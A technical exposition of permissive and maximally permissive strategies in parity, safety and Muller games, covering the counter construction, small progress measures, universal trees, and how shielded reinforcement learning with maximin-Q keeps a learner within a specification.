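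They leave out the proof, but it is easy to see why the result holds. Whether a move obeys φ₁ depends only on the vertices at its two ends, so no automaton is necessary. A program can check each move separately and treat every violating move as a move to a forbidden vertex. It then runs the removal algorithm, counting the moves that are still safe at each of the system's vertices. When the algorithm removes a vertex, the program updates only the vertices with a move into it, so it handles each move at most once.

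The strategy is memoryless except when φ₀ restricts the first move and the play can later return to its starting vertex. It then needs one bit of memory, because it has to allow moves on the return that it blocks at the start.

### Supervisory control

Control engineers have a similar theory, *supervisory control*, which goes back to work by Ramadge and Wonham in 1987. In this theory, a largest solution exists whenever any solution does, even though the usual requirements include one that looks like liveness. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) explains how the two theories are related.

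The system under control, called the *plant*, produces a sequence of events, such as the steps of a machine on an assembly line. A *supervisor* watches the events and can disable some of them, but not those that are uncontrollable. It never chooses which event happens. In one example, a coffee machine has one recipe that grinds once and another that grinds twice. After the first grind, the supervisor leaves both "grind" and "brew" enabled, and the plant does one or the other. A permissive strategy similarly leaves the choice to the learner.

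The plant's *marked* states are those in which a task is complete. A supervisor is *non-blocking* if every state the controlled plant can reach has a path to a marked state. This rules out deadlocks, in which the plant stops before finishing its task, and livelocks, in which it keeps running but can no longer finish.

Ehlers and colleagues combine all the safe and non-blocking supervisors to prove that a largest one exists. After each history, the combined supervisor enables every event that at least one of them enables. Each supervisor must first be adjusted so that it enables only uncontrollable events after histories it would have prevented. Suppose that the plant can produce *c*₁ and then *c*₂, and that *c*₂ must never happen. One supervisor enables *c*₁ but always disables *c*₂. Another disables *c*₁ and leaves *c*₂ enabled, which is harmless on its own because *c*₂ can only follow *c*₁.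 Without the adjustment, their combination would allow *c*₁ followed by *c*₂.

After the adjustment, every history that the combined supervisor allows is also allowed by one of the original supervisors, so it is safe. It also has a continuation to a marked state, because that original supervisor allows one and the combined supervisor still allows it.

The same reasoning fails for parity games because their plays are infinite. If we combine the strategies σₙ from the earlier proof, each finite beginning of the losing play *P* is allowed by one of them, so the combination allows *P* even though no single σₙ does. This problem does not arise in basic supervisory control, where specifications restrict only finite histories.

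The two kinds of requirement also differ in content. Write A for "on every play", E for "on some play" and *m* for "the state is marked". Then

- A□◇*m* requires every play to visit marked states infinitely often.
- A□E◇*m* requires that at every step of every play, some continuation reaches a marked state.

Non-blocking is the second of these formulas. It requires a good continuation to exist, but the play need not take it. A single play can neither satisfy nor violate this condition, so the result of Bernet and colleagues does not apply to it, and there is no contradiction.

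Ehlers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small graph. The environment starts the play in one of two states, and from either state the system can move to the other or to a goal. If every play must reach the goal, the system may go back and forth any finite number of times but not forever, so no winning strategy contains all the others. If the goal must only remain reachable, the system can allow every move, because the goal is always one move away.

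An algorithm can compute a largest non-blocking supervisor by repeatedly deleting states from which no path leads to a marked state, along with states from which an uncontrollable event leads to a violation. Each deletion may cut the last path from some other state to a marked one, so the algorithm repeats the check until there are no more states to delete. With *n* states in the plant and *m* in the automaton for the specification, this takes time proportional to *n*²*m*² in the worst case, compared with *nm* if every loop in the plant contains a marked state.

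For a learning robot, non-blocking is a weak substitute for liveness. It keeps a path to the charger open, but a robot that earns more reward elsewhere may never take that path. The path may also depend on moves that an adversarial environment could simply never make.

### When the system sees only part of the state

All these results assume that the system always knows the current vertex. If it doesn't, even a safety specification may have no largest strategy. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and chooses the left or right lane at each. Changing lanes between the junctions causes a crash, and the robot's sensors give the same readings in both lanes. "Always left" and "always right" are both safe. But if the allowed moves depend only on the sensor readings, a strategy that includes both must allow both lanes at both junctions, so it also allows left followed by right.

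The problem disappears if the robot remembers its own moves, because after a left at the first junction the strategy can allow only the left lane at the second. More generally, a system that remembers its observations and actions can keep track of every vertex where the play might currently be. Each such set of vertices becomes a single vertex in a new game, and a set is forbidden if it contains a forbidden vertex. The system always knows which set it is in, so the removal algorithm again finds a largest strategy. *Towards Responsible AI* likewise uses safety games for agents whose observations arrive late. The new game can be much larger than the original, with up to 2ⁿ − 1 vertices for a graph with *n* vertices.

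## How a permissive strategy is extracted from a parity game

The removal algorithm finds the largest winning strategy of a safety game. Most parity games have no largest winning strategy, but Bernet and colleagues apply the same algorithm to them by first converting them to safety games. They add a memory that counts visits to odd priorities, treat an overflow as a forbidden vertex, and solve the resulting safety game. The largest winning strategy of that game is a permissive strategy for the original parity game.

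### A limit on odd priorities

Every losing play visits some odd priority infinitely often and, from some point on, never visits a smaller one. A memory could therefore detect every losing play by counting the visits to each odd priority since the last visit to a smaller one, and stop the play when a count exceeds a limit. The limit must be high enough to permit every play that a memoryless winning strategy allows.

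Let *n*ₚ be the number of vertices with odd priority *p*. If the system follows a memoryless winning strategy, no play visits priority *p* more than *n*ₚ times without visiting a smaller priority in between. Otherwise the play would visit some vertex with priority *p* twice, and *p* would be the smallest priority on the loop between the two visits. Because the strategy is memoryless, it would allow this loop every time, and the environment could repeat its own moves. The play could then go round the loop forever, and the system would lose.

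A robot alone on a four-by-four grid must keep returning to a charger. The charger's cell has priority 0 and the other 15 cells have priority 1, so the limit is 15. The original specification sets no deadline for returning, but the limit allows the robot at most 15 consecutive visits to cells without the charger. Every memoryless winning strategy stays within this limit. One such strategy tours all 16 cells in a circle and makes exactly 15 visits to other cells between visits to the charger, so a lower limit would exclude a strategy that a permissive strategy has to include.

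### The counter

The memory of Bernet and colleagues has one digit *m*ₚ for each odd priority *p*, which runs from 0 to *n*ₚ. The digits stand in the order *m*₁, *m*₃, *m*₅ and so on, and the leftmost is the most significant, as in an ordinary number. All digits start at 0. Each time the play leaves a vertex with priority *p*, the memory *m* changes to a new value up(*m*, *p*):

- If *p* is even, every digit for a priority larger than *p* becomes 0.
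- If *p* is odd and *m*ₚ is below *n*ₚ, then *m*ₚ rises by 1 and every digit to its right becomes 0.
- If *p* is odd and *m*ₚ is already *n*ₚ, the increase carries over to the next digit on the left, which follows the same rule. If every digit from *m*₁ to *m*ₚ is full, the memory becomes ⊤, which stands for overflow, and stays there.

(The formula that Bernet and colleagues print for even priorities leaves one digit too many unchanged. Their proof and their algorithm both use the rule given here.)

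Suppose one vertex has priority 1 and two have priority 3, so that *m*₁ can be 0 or 1 and *m*₃ can be 0, 1 or 2:

| Priority of the vertex the play leaves | *m*₁ | *m*₃ | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | *m*₃ rises |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | *m*₃ returns to 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | *m*₃ rises |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | *m*₃ rises and is now full |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | the increase carries over to *m*₁ |
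| 4 | 1 | 0 | nothing changes, as there is no digit above 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | *m*₃ rises |
| 1 | ⊤ | ⊤ | *m*₁ is full and has no digit to its left |

Until a digit carries, *m*ₚ is the number of visits to priority *p* since the last visit to a smaller priority. Under a memoryless winning strategy, this number never exceeds *n*ₚ, so no digit carries and the memory never overflows.

### The product game and its largest strategy

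The safety game keeps track of the counter along with the vertex. Each of its positions is a pair (*v*, *m*), which belongs to whoever owns *v* in the original game. For every original move from *v* to *v′*, the safety game has the move

(*v*, *m*) → (*v′*, up(*m*, Ω(*v*))),

where Ω(*v*) is the priority of *v*. The forbidden positions are those with *m* = ⊤. The removal algorithm finds the set *W* of positions from which the system can avoid overflow forever.

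This gives a strategy σ for the original game that stores the counter in its memory, starting from all zeros. At one of the system's vertices *v*, with memory *m*, σ allows a move to *v′* exactly when (*v′*, up(*m*, Ω(*v*))) is in *W*.

The strategy σ is winning because every play that violates the parity condition eventually overflows the memory, and σ never allows an overflow. In such a play, the smallest priority *p* visited infinitely often is odd, and after a certain step the play visits nothing smaller. From then on, every visit to *p* adds 1 to the number formed by the digits *m*₁, *m*₃, …, *m*ₚ. Visits to larger priorities never reduce this number, because they only reset digits further to the right, and a carry from those digits can only increase it. The number has (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₃ + 1)…(*n*ₚ + 1) possible values, so the memory overflows after at most that many further visits to *p*.

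The strategy σ is permissive because it allows every play allowed by any memoryless strategy τ that wins from a vertex *v*. If the counter starts at zero in *v*, no play that τ allows makes it overflow, so τ also wins the safety game. The largest strategy of a safety game includes every winning strategy, so it allows every play that τ allows, and therefore σ does too.

The two arguments also show that the system can win the parity game from *v* exactly when *v* with an all-zero counter is in *W*. A program that solves safety games can therefore solve parity games.

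The counter rejects every losing play but also some winning ones, which is consistent with the result that only games that are effectively safety games have a largest winning strategy. In the three-vertex game, for example, it stops a play that visits *c* twice, although such a play can still win. Bernet and colleagues note that other memories would give other permissive strategies. Their strategy allows more than the definition requires. Neider and colleagues point out that it includes every strategy, with or without memory, that never visits an odd priority *p* more than *n*ₚ times without visiting a smaller priority in between.

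### One value per vertex

The safety game can be very large. If a parity game has 200 vertices and ten odd priorities, each on ten vertices, the counter has 11¹⁰ values, or about 26 billion, and the safety game has more than five trillion positions. But a table with one counter value for each of the 200 vertices is enough to describe the strategy.

Of two different counter values, the smaller is the one with the smaller digit at the leftmost position where they differ, and ⊤ is larger than all others. If *m* is at most *m′*, then up(*m*, *p*) is at most up(*m′*, *p*) for every priority *p*. A system that can avoid overflow with a certain counter value can therefore do so with any smaller one by making the same moves.

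This requires the carry rule. Without it, the value (0, 2) in the example above would overflow at the next visit to priority 3, while the larger value (1, 0) would only rise to (1, 1). With the carry, (0, 2) becomes (1, 0), which is still smaller than (1, 1).

Each vertex *v* therefore has a largest counter value *M*(*v*) with which the system can still win from *v* in the safety game. It can also win with every smaller value and with no larger one. If the system cannot win from *v* at all, *M*(*v*) has the value ⊥, which is smaller than every other. The strategy now takes a short form. At vertex *v* with memory *m*, it allows the move to *v′* if

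up(*m*, Ω(*v*)) ≤ *M*(*v′*).

For the robot and its charger, *M* gives a cell *k* steps from the charger the value 15 − *k*, because the robot needs *k* steps to get back. The strategy allows any step to a cell from which the robot can still reach the charger in time. Sixteen numbers describe the whole strategy, whereas the safety game has 256 positions without overflow.

### The fixpoint algorithm

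Bernet and colleagues compute *M* without building the safety game. Their algorithm starts with estimates that are too high and lowers them until they are right. It uses a function down(*m*, *p*), the largest counter value that is still at most *m* after a visit to priority *p*:

- If *p* is even, down(*m*, *p*) keeps the digits for priorities below *p* and sets all later digits to their maximum.
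- If *p* is odd, it subtracts 1 from *m*ₚ, borrowing from the left if *m*ₚ is 0, and sets every digit to the right of the reduced one to its maximum. If there is nothing to borrow, the result is ⊥.

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Give every vertex the highest possible estimate, with each digit *m*ₚ equal to *n*ₚ.
2. Choose a vertex *v* and look at the estimates of all vertices to which it has a move. If *v* belongs to the system, take the highest of these estimates. If it belongs to the environment, take the lowest. Call the result *m′*.
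3. If the estimate of *v* is larger than down(*m′*, Ω(*v*)), lower it to that value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no estimate can fall any further.

In the three-vertex game, only *c* has an odd priority, so the counter has a single digit, 0 or 1. All three estimates start at 1. The only move from *c* goes to *b*, and a visit to *c* adds 1 to the counter. The counter must be 0 at *c* to be at most 1 at *b*, so the algorithm lowers the estimate of *c* to 0. Vertices *a* and *b* have priority 2, which leaves the counter unchanged, and both can move to *b*, whose estimate is 1. The algorithm therefore stops with *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.

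The resulting strategy allows *a* → *c* only while the counter is 0 and always allows the other four moves. Once the play has left *c*, the counter stays at 1 because the game has no priority 0 to reset it. For plays that start at *a* or *b*, this is the strategy that allows one detour. A play that starts at *c* has already made its one visit there.

The run becomes longer if the environment owns *a* and *b*. It can then keep going round the loop through *c*, and the system cannot win from anywhere. The estimates fall as follows:

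| Estimate that the algorithm lowers | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *c* | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *a* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 | ⊥ |
| *a* | ⊥ | 0 | ⊥ |
| *b* | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |

The algorithm never lowers the estimate of a vertex *v* below its true value *M*(*v*). Suppose no estimate is below its true value yet, and the algorithm is about to lower the estimate of a system vertex *v*. With the counter at *M*(*v*), the system has a winning move to some *v′*, so up(*M*(*v*), Ω(*v*)) is at most *M*(*v′*), and hence at most the estimate of *v′*. By the definition of down, the new estimate of *v* is therefore at least *M*(*v*). The same argument works for the environment's vertices, except that it must cover every move from them.

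The final estimates are not too high either. When the algorithm stops, every system vertex with an estimate other than ⊥ has at least one move that keeps the counter within the next vertex's estimate, and every move from an environment vertex with such an estimate does the same. The system can therefore keep the counter within the estimates forever, so the counter never overflows.

The algorithm starts from the top because only the largest table that passes the test in step 4 gives the permissive strategy. Any table that passes gives a winning strategy from the vertices it does not mark ⊥. In the original three-vertex game, the table *a* = 0, *b* = 0, *c* = ⊥ also passes, because no estimate can fall further. It describes the no-detour strategy for plays from *a* and *b*, which wins but is not permissive, and it wrongly marks *c* as lost. Bernet and colleagues left open whether a program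 can check in polynomial time that a given table is the largest.

For a game with *n* vertices and *d* different priorities, the algorithm's stated bounds are O(*n*^(*d*/2 + 1)) time and O(*nd* log *n*) memory. The running time depends on how often an estimate can fall, which is at most (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₃ + 1)… times per vertex. The memory requirement is small because the program stores only the current table. In 2002, these bounds matched the best known for the easier problem of finding the winning region.

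The match is expected, because Marcin Jurdziński had published the same algorithm two years earlier. He presented it as a way to find winning regions, but it also computes permissive strategies, which had not yet been defined. His method, *small progress measures*, gives each vertex a counter that starts at zero and rises. Subtracting each digit of *M*(*v*) from that digit's maximum gives his value for *v*. His value is how much of the counter the system may still need from *v* onwards, whereas *M*(*v*) is how much it can already have used.

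### How small the memory can be

The table is compact, but the strategy's memory must be able to hold every counter value, and the number of possible values can grow exponentially with the number of priorities. Bernet and colleagues asked whether a smaller memory would be enough, and observed that a polynomial-size memory would also give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games, because one could then build and solve the safety game.

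A *separating automaton* for games with *n* vertices reads the priorities of a play one at a time and can reject the play at any step. It must reject every play that violates the parity condition, but it must never reject a play that a memoryless winning strategy allows in a game with at most *n* vertices. It can accept or reject any other play. The counter is such an automaton if each digit can go up to *n*. The two proofs above use only these properties, so any deterministic separating automaton can replace the counter, and the largest strategy of the new safety game is again permissive.

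Much smaller automata than the counter exist. *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time* (Calude, Jain and colleagues, 2017) gave an algorithm that solves a parity game with *n* vertices and *m* priorities in time O(*n*^(log *m* + 6)). *Quasi-polynomial* means that the exponent grows only like a power of the logarithm of the game's size. With 100 priorities, the exponent is below 13, compared with 51 in the bound from 2002. Two more quasi-polynomial algorithms followed, and *Parity games and universal graphs* (2018) argues that all three can be understood as ways of building a separating automaton.

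We can see where the saving comes from by arranging the values of a two-digit counter as a tree, in which the first digit gives the branch and the second gives the leaf on that branch. If both digits run from 0 to 2, the tree has nine leaves. But a game with three vertices has only three entries in its table, so it can use at most three leaves at once. If two of them are on one branch, only one is left for the other branches. A tree with five leaves is therefore enough, with one leaf on the first branch, three on the second and one on the third. Any three leaves of the larger tree can be matched to leaves of this smaller one, keeping their order from left to right and which of them share a branch.

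A tree with this property for every choice of *n* leaves is a *universal tree*. In larger games the same reduction recurs at every level, because only one branch can hold more than half of the leaves, so the tree's size falls from exponential to quasi-polynomial. *Succinct progress measures for solving parity games* (Jurdziński and Lazić, 2017) improves the older progress measures by coding such trees compactly. Its algorithm also runs in quasi-polynomial time, and it reduces the space required from quasi-polynomial to quasi-linear, only slightly more than proportional to the size of the game.

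*Universal trees grow inside separating automata* (Czerwiński, Daviaud and colleagues, 2018) proves that little further saving is possible, because every universal tree has at least quasi-polynomial size and every separating automaton contains a universal tree among its states. The smallest separating automaton and the smallest universal tree have the same size.

This answers the question from 2002 for memories of the kind that Bernet and colleagues used, which read only priorities and work for every game of a given size. The size of such a memory can be quasi-polynomial but not polynomial. A particular game may need far less memory. The three-vertex game needs one bit, and a safety game needs none. A designer with one fixed game can also use a memory that depends on its graph, and the lower bound does not directly apply to such a memory.

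A smaller memory can reject more of the plays that no memoryless strategy allows. The nine-leaf counter accepts every play that the five-leaf tree accepts, and some others. Both give permissive strategies, but a learner may have more freedom with the larger one.

### Whether parity games have a polynomial algorithm

The lower bound rules out polynomial separating automata, but a polynomial algorithm for parity games might not need them. *Attractors Is All You Need* (2025) presents an algorithm that repeatedly removes regions whose winner is certain, taking time proportional to *n*²(*n* + *m*) for *n* vertices and *m* moves. But this result has not replaced the older bound. Almost a year later, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) still refers to the quasi-polynomial algorithms as the known ones for parity games.

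There has also been progress on mean-payoff games without a parity condition, in which only the long-run average of the weights matters. A program can translate a parity game into a mean-payoff game by giving each priority a weight so large that it outweighs all less important ones. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, includes quasi-polynomial algorithms for mean-payoff games and for stochastic games, where chance makes some of the moves. The bound for parity games remains quasi-polynomial.

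*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (November 2026) concerns games with a fixed number of random positions. A translated parity game has none, so it is the simplest case. The translation produces weights of up to about *n*ᵈ, which have only about *d* log *n* digits. The algorithm would therefore solve parity games in polynomial time if its running time is polynomial in the number of digits, but not if it is polynomial only in the weights themselves.

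A polynomial-time algorithm for parity games would identify the winning region faster. One could also use it to find an ordinary memoryless strategy by deleting moves one at a time and checking that the system can still win. The lower bound on memory would remain, because a permissive strategy would still need enough memory to distinguish the plays it must allow from those that lose.

### Muller games

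The same approach works for Muller games. Memoryless strategies are not enough to win these games, so they cannot supply the limit. Neider and colleagues instead include the limit in their definition of permissiveness. The opponent's score for a set counts complete visits to that set, and the limit keeps every such score below 3.

For each set that would make the opponent win, the strategy's memory stores the set's score and the vertices visited so far towards the next complete visit to the set. Two finite plays lead to the same position of the safety game if they end at the same vertex with the same stored information. A position is forbidden if some score has reached 3. The largest strategy of this safety game is winning, because an opponent can win only if one of these scores grows without limit. It is also permissive, because it includes every strategy that keeps the scores below 3.

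In their three-cell corridor, suppose the play starts in the middle and the system goes left. If it went left again after the play returned to the middle, the opponent could hold the play at the left end for an extra step and then move back, raising the score of "left and middle" to 3. The strategy therefore allows only the right end, and the same reasoning applies after every later trip. The system can choose which end to visit first, but must then alternate.

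If the play starts at the left end, the strategy allows one repeat, because the first stay there adds less to the score. The specification permits much more freedom, since the robot could visit the left end a hundred times in a row before each trip to the right and still win.

For a Muller game with *n* vertices, the safety game has at most (*n*!)³ positions. For the corridor, this bound is 216, and the game has 23 positions. With ten vertices, the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁹. An ordinary winning strategy can use fewer memory values, because it can round the scores up and keep only the highest combinations it needs. The permissive strategy of Neider and colleagues uses all positions in the safety game's winning region, because rounding up would make it block moves that are still safe. To reduce the work, they solve smaller games that each track only some of the opponent's sets, and remove the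 positions that are lost there before they build the full game. In the worst case, the full game is still necessary.

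## Learning inside a permissive strategy: why the specification holds

A permissive strategy blocks moves that could break the specification, and Wen and colleagues use a reinforcement learner to choose among the rest. The learner plays in a game with the blocked moves removed, so it can explore freely without being given the specification.

### The four steps

The designer starts with a game graph and a specification that the system can win. The rewards are unknown, but none of them is negative. The method then has four steps:

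1. Compute a permissive strategy, or a maximally permissive one if it exists.
2. Build the *restricted game*. Its vertices are pairs (*v*, *m*) of an original vertex and a value of the strategy's memory. At the system's vertices, only the moves that the strategy allows remain. The environment keeps all its moves.
3. Let a reinforcement learning algorithm find the strategy with the highest reward in the restricted game. This game has no specification, because every play in it counts as a win.
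4. Translate the result back. If the learned strategy picks a move at (*v*, *m*), the final strategy makes that move at *v* when its memory value is *m*.

For the first step, Wen and colleagues use slugs, a program that handles specifications combining step-by-step rules with requirements of the form "if the environment keeps doing these things, the system must keep doing those".

In the three-vertex game, where the system must visit *c* only finitely often, the counter method gave a strategy that allows *a* → *c* only until the play has left *c* once. Its one bit of memory changes from 0 to 1 at that point. For plays that start at *a*, the restricted game has five vertices:

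| Vertex | Moves to |
|---|---|
| (*a*, 0) | (*b*, 0), (*c*, 0) |
| (*b*, 0) | (*a*, 0), (*b*, 0) |
| (*c*, 0) | (*b*, 1) |
| (*a*, 1) | (*b*, 1) |
| (*b*, 1) | (*a*, 1), (*b*, 1) |

No path through this graph visits *c* more than once, so a learner could move through it at random forever and still win the original game.

The learner's state must include the memory as well as the vertex. Suppose that *a* → *c* earns a reward of 1, all other moves earn nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. At (*a*, 0), moving to *c* is worth 1. Moving to *b* is worth 0.81, because the learner can return to *a* and earn the reward two moves later. At (*a*, 1), no reward is left to earn. A learner with a single set of Q-values for *a* could not distinguish the two situations.

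### The worst-case objective and maximin-Q

Wen and colleagues score a strategy μ from a vertex *v* by the lowest discounted reward of any play that it allows:

J(μ, *v*) = inf (R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …), over all plays from *v* that follow μ.

Here Rₖ is the reward for the system's *k*-th move, so the environment's moves add no discounting. The aim is to find a winning strategy with the highest J from every starting vertex.

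In the restricted game, this problem no longer needs a separate condition that the strategy be winning, so it becomes an ordinary discounted game between two opponents. Both players in such a game have optimal strategies that are deterministic and memoryless, a result that Wen and colleagues take from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work. The learner therefore only has to find one best move for each of the system's vertices.

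They use an algorithm called *maximin-Q*. It is Q-learning with a minimum over the environment's replies. *Finite-Time Analysis of Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) gives the rule for players who alternate. Suppose the system makes move *a* at vertex *s* and receives reward *r*, the environment replies with *b*, and the system's next turn is at *s′*. The update is

Q(*s*, *a*, *b*) ← Q(*s*, *a*, *b*) + α [ *r* + γ max min Q(*s′*, *a′*, *b′*) − Q(*s*, *a*, *b*) ]

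where the maximum runs over the allowed moves *a′* at *s′*, and the minimum runs over all the replies *b′* that the environment could make to *a′*.

For example, suppose *s′* has two allowed moves. The replies to the first have Q-values of 9 and 2, and the replies to the second have Q-values of 6 and 5. The first move guarantees only 2 and the second guarantees 5, so the rule uses 5. With *r* = 1 and γ = 0.9, the update moves the old Q-value toward 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the old value is 3 and α is 0.1, the new value is 3.25. An ordinary Q-learner trained against a mild opponent might prefer the first move, because it would rarely meet the reply worth 2.

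*A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) proves that Q-learning converges in alternating games under two main conditions. The learner must update every Q-value infinitely often. The step sizes for each Q-value must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

The proof relies on the fact that if two tables of Q-values differ by at most *d* in every entry, their maxima differ by at most *d*, and so do their minima. Discounting then multiplies the difference by γ. If the learner could update the whole table at once with exact information, each sweep would shrink the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. With γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps would bring it below 1% of its initial size. A real learner updates one entry at a time and takes much longer.

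### Why every play satisfies the specification

The argument for correctness has three premises:

- The game graph contains every move that the environment can make.
- The permissive strategy is winning.
- The learner makes only moves that the strategy allows.

The first and third premises imply that the two players' moves always form a path through the restricted game. Each path corresponds to exactly one play that the permissive strategy allows in the original game. The second premise implies that all those plays satisfy the specification.

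The specification holds during exploration as well as in the final behaviour. The learner can change its Q-values mid-play, pick moves at random, or repeat a poor move thousands of times. The resulting play may not follow any fixed strategy the learner held, but it is still a path through the restricted game. The learner also never gets stuck, because a non-deterministic strategy always allows at least one move.

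None of the premises concerns the reward or whether learning converges. Even if the reward for a collision were a million points, the robot could never collect it, because no path in the restricted game contains a collision. A learner that never improves satisfies the specification just as reliably as one that has found the best strategy. The specification would also hold if another algorithm replaced maximin-Q, including one based on a neural network, as long as it chose only from the allowed moves.

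The third premise requires the system to keep track of the strategy's memory correctly. If a fault resets the bit in the three-vertex game to 0 in the middle of a play, the system can make another detour through *c*. If the fault recurs after every detour, the play may keep returning to *c* forever. A memoryless strategy, such as the one for collision avoidance, does not have this weakness. The first premise is harder to guarantee, because a real environment may make moves that the designer left out of the graph.

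### When the learned strategy is optimal

Optimality also requires that the permissive strategy include all winning strategies and that the learner converge to an optimal strategy of the restricted game.

Let μ be any winning strategy for the original game. If the permissive strategy is maximal, it includes μ, so the system can follow μ in the restricted game with the same worst-case reward. The learner converges to a strategy that does at least as well as any other in the restricted game, including μ. Theorem 1 of Wen and colleagues states that, for step-by-step rules of the form φ₀ ∧ □φ₁, the four steps yield a winning strategy with the highest possible worst-case reward.

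A permissive strategy that is not maximal excludes some winning strategies. These use moves missing from the restricted game, so the learner cannot find out how much reward they would yield. If the learner converges, its strategy is still at least as good as every memoryless winning strategy, because a permissive strategy includes all of those. But a better winning strategy with more memory may exist, and Wen and colleagues observed such a loss of reward when they added liveness requirements to the robot's task. The specification still holds, because the correctness argument does not depend on the strategy being maximal.

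Convergence can also fail, because it requires the learner to see every reply infinitely often, and the environment chooses the replies. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) gives a simple example of an opponent that makes learning useless. The learner wants to reach a target, and the opponent moves first. One of the opponent's moves leads straight to the target. An opponent that wants to win would never make this move in actual play, but it can make it every time during training, so the learner never sees the rest of the game.

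Their example comes from a setting with unknown transition probabilities, but the two robots could have a similar problem. If the environment robot stays in one corner throughout training, the system robot never learns what rewards its moves bring when the environment robot is elsewhere. It may choose badly when the environment robot leaves the corner, although it still won't collide.

Training often has to stop before the learner has seen much of the game. In *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025) show that the resulting strategy can then do much worse than its Q-values indicate. A damaging reply that the learner has never seen keeps its initial Q-value, and if that value is too high, the reply does not lower the minimum as it should. As a partial remedy, they use a known set of opponent strategies to decide which situations the learner explores. The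 strategy then achieves the reward given by its final Q-values, at least against those opponents. In a restricted game, stopping early can lower the reward, but it cannot cause a violation of the specification.

*Probably Approximately Correct Learning in Stochastic Games with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Wen and Topcu, 2016) extends learning with a fixed specification and an unknown reward to games in which moves have random outcomes with unknown probabilities. The result applies when the system can win and the specification translates into a deterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts a play if it visits certain states infinitely often. In these games, for any ε > 0, some memoryless strategy satisfies the specification with probability 1 and comes within ε of the best discounted reward. The paper's algorithm learns such a strategy efficiently, with high probability.

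### The collision-avoidance experiment

Wen and colleagues tested the method on the game with two robots. The robots start in different cells, and the system robot moves first. It earns a reward of 1 whenever its move ends in a cell diagonal to the environment robot, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9. The researchers ran the method on a laptop with a 2.4 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory:

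| Grid | Vertices in the restricted game | Extracting the strategy (seconds) | Learning (seconds) | Learning iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 120 | 0.10 | 4.28 | 90,000 |
| 4 × 4 | 432 | 0.21 | 16.35 | 320,000 |
| 5 × 5 | 1,120 | 2.20 | 43.12 | 850,000 |
| 6 × 6 | 2,400 | 19.40 | 88.69 | 1,810,000 |
| 8 × 8 | 7,840 | 30.29 | 305.77 | 6,050,000 |
| 10 × 10 | 19,440 | 300.00 | 771.73 | 15,620,000 |

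None of these iterations could include a collision, because the restricted game contains none. The researchers did not run an ordinary learner for comparison.

From the smallest grid to the largest, the number of vertices grows by a factor of 162 and the learning time by a factor of 180. The number of iterations per system vertex stays between about 1,250 and 1,600. The extraction time grows by a factor of 3,000, much faster than the linear bound for such specifications, probably because slugs is built for a wider class of specifications.

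On the four-by-four grid, the learned values of the system's vertices are 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29. To see that these are optimal, suppose that the environment robot can prevent the system robot from earning anything on its first *k* moves. Each later move earns at most 1, so no strategy can guarantee more than

γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + γᵏ⁺² + … = γᵏ / (1 − γ) = 10 × 0.9ᵏ.

For *k* = 0, 1, 2 and 3, this limit is 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29, exactly the values that the learner found.

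The system robot can reach the limit because, once it is diagonal to the environment robot, it can be diagonal again after every later move and earn a reward of 1 each time. It steps sideways if the environment robot steps next to it, and follows in the same direction if the environment robot steps away.

The experiment is a favourable case for the method because the specification is a pure safety rule, so a maximally permissive strategy exists, and the game is small enough for a table of Q-values. It confirms that the learner can converge in practice when all the premises hold.

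### Turning the specification into a reward

The other main approach gives the learner a reward for satisfying the specification and leaves all its moves available. The designer doesn't need a game graph, and the method still works when no strategy can guarantee the specification, because the learner can try to maximize the probability of satisfying it.

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games*, do this for any LTL formula, in games with an opponent and unknown transition probabilities. They translate the formula into a deterministic parity automaton and derive rewards and discount factors from its priorities. In terms of the convention that the smallest recurring priority decides the winner, a vertex with priority *p* has

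- a reward of ε^(*p*+1) if *p* is even, and 0 if *p* is odd
- a discount factor of 1 − ε^(*p*+1), which applies to all later rewards,

where ε is a small positive number. Smaller priorities have a larger effect on the total, which always lies between 0 and 1. For any fixed pair of memoryless strategies, Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the expected total approaches the probability of satisfying the specification as ε approaches 0.

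For a fixed ε, the total can favour the wrong strategy. Suppose a robot must keep returning to a charger, which has priority 0, while all other places have priority 1. It can forever repeat a tour that passes the charger every 16 steps, which certainly satisfies the specification, or it can take a short cut to a charger where it can stay, with a 10% risk of breaking down on the way. With ε = 0.01, the tour is worth about 0.87 and the short cut about 0.90, so the learner chooses the short cut. With ε = 0.001, the tour is worth about 0.985, so the learner chooses the tour. But if the tour took 120 steps, it would be worth only about 0.89 at ε = 0.001, and ε would have to be smaller.

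The designer therefore can't choose a safe ε without knowing something about the environment. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, cite a general result that even for the simple task of reaching a target, no translation into discounted rewards preserves optimality or near-optimality. A tiny ε is safer but makes learning very slow. Bozkurt and colleagues note that with seven priorities and ε = 0.01, one of the discount factors is 1 − 10⁻¹⁴. They reduce the problem by introducing separate rewards and discount factors only when the learner needs them. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, likewise criticises earlier methods with optimality guarantees for needing too much data and leaving it unclear how to set their key parameters.

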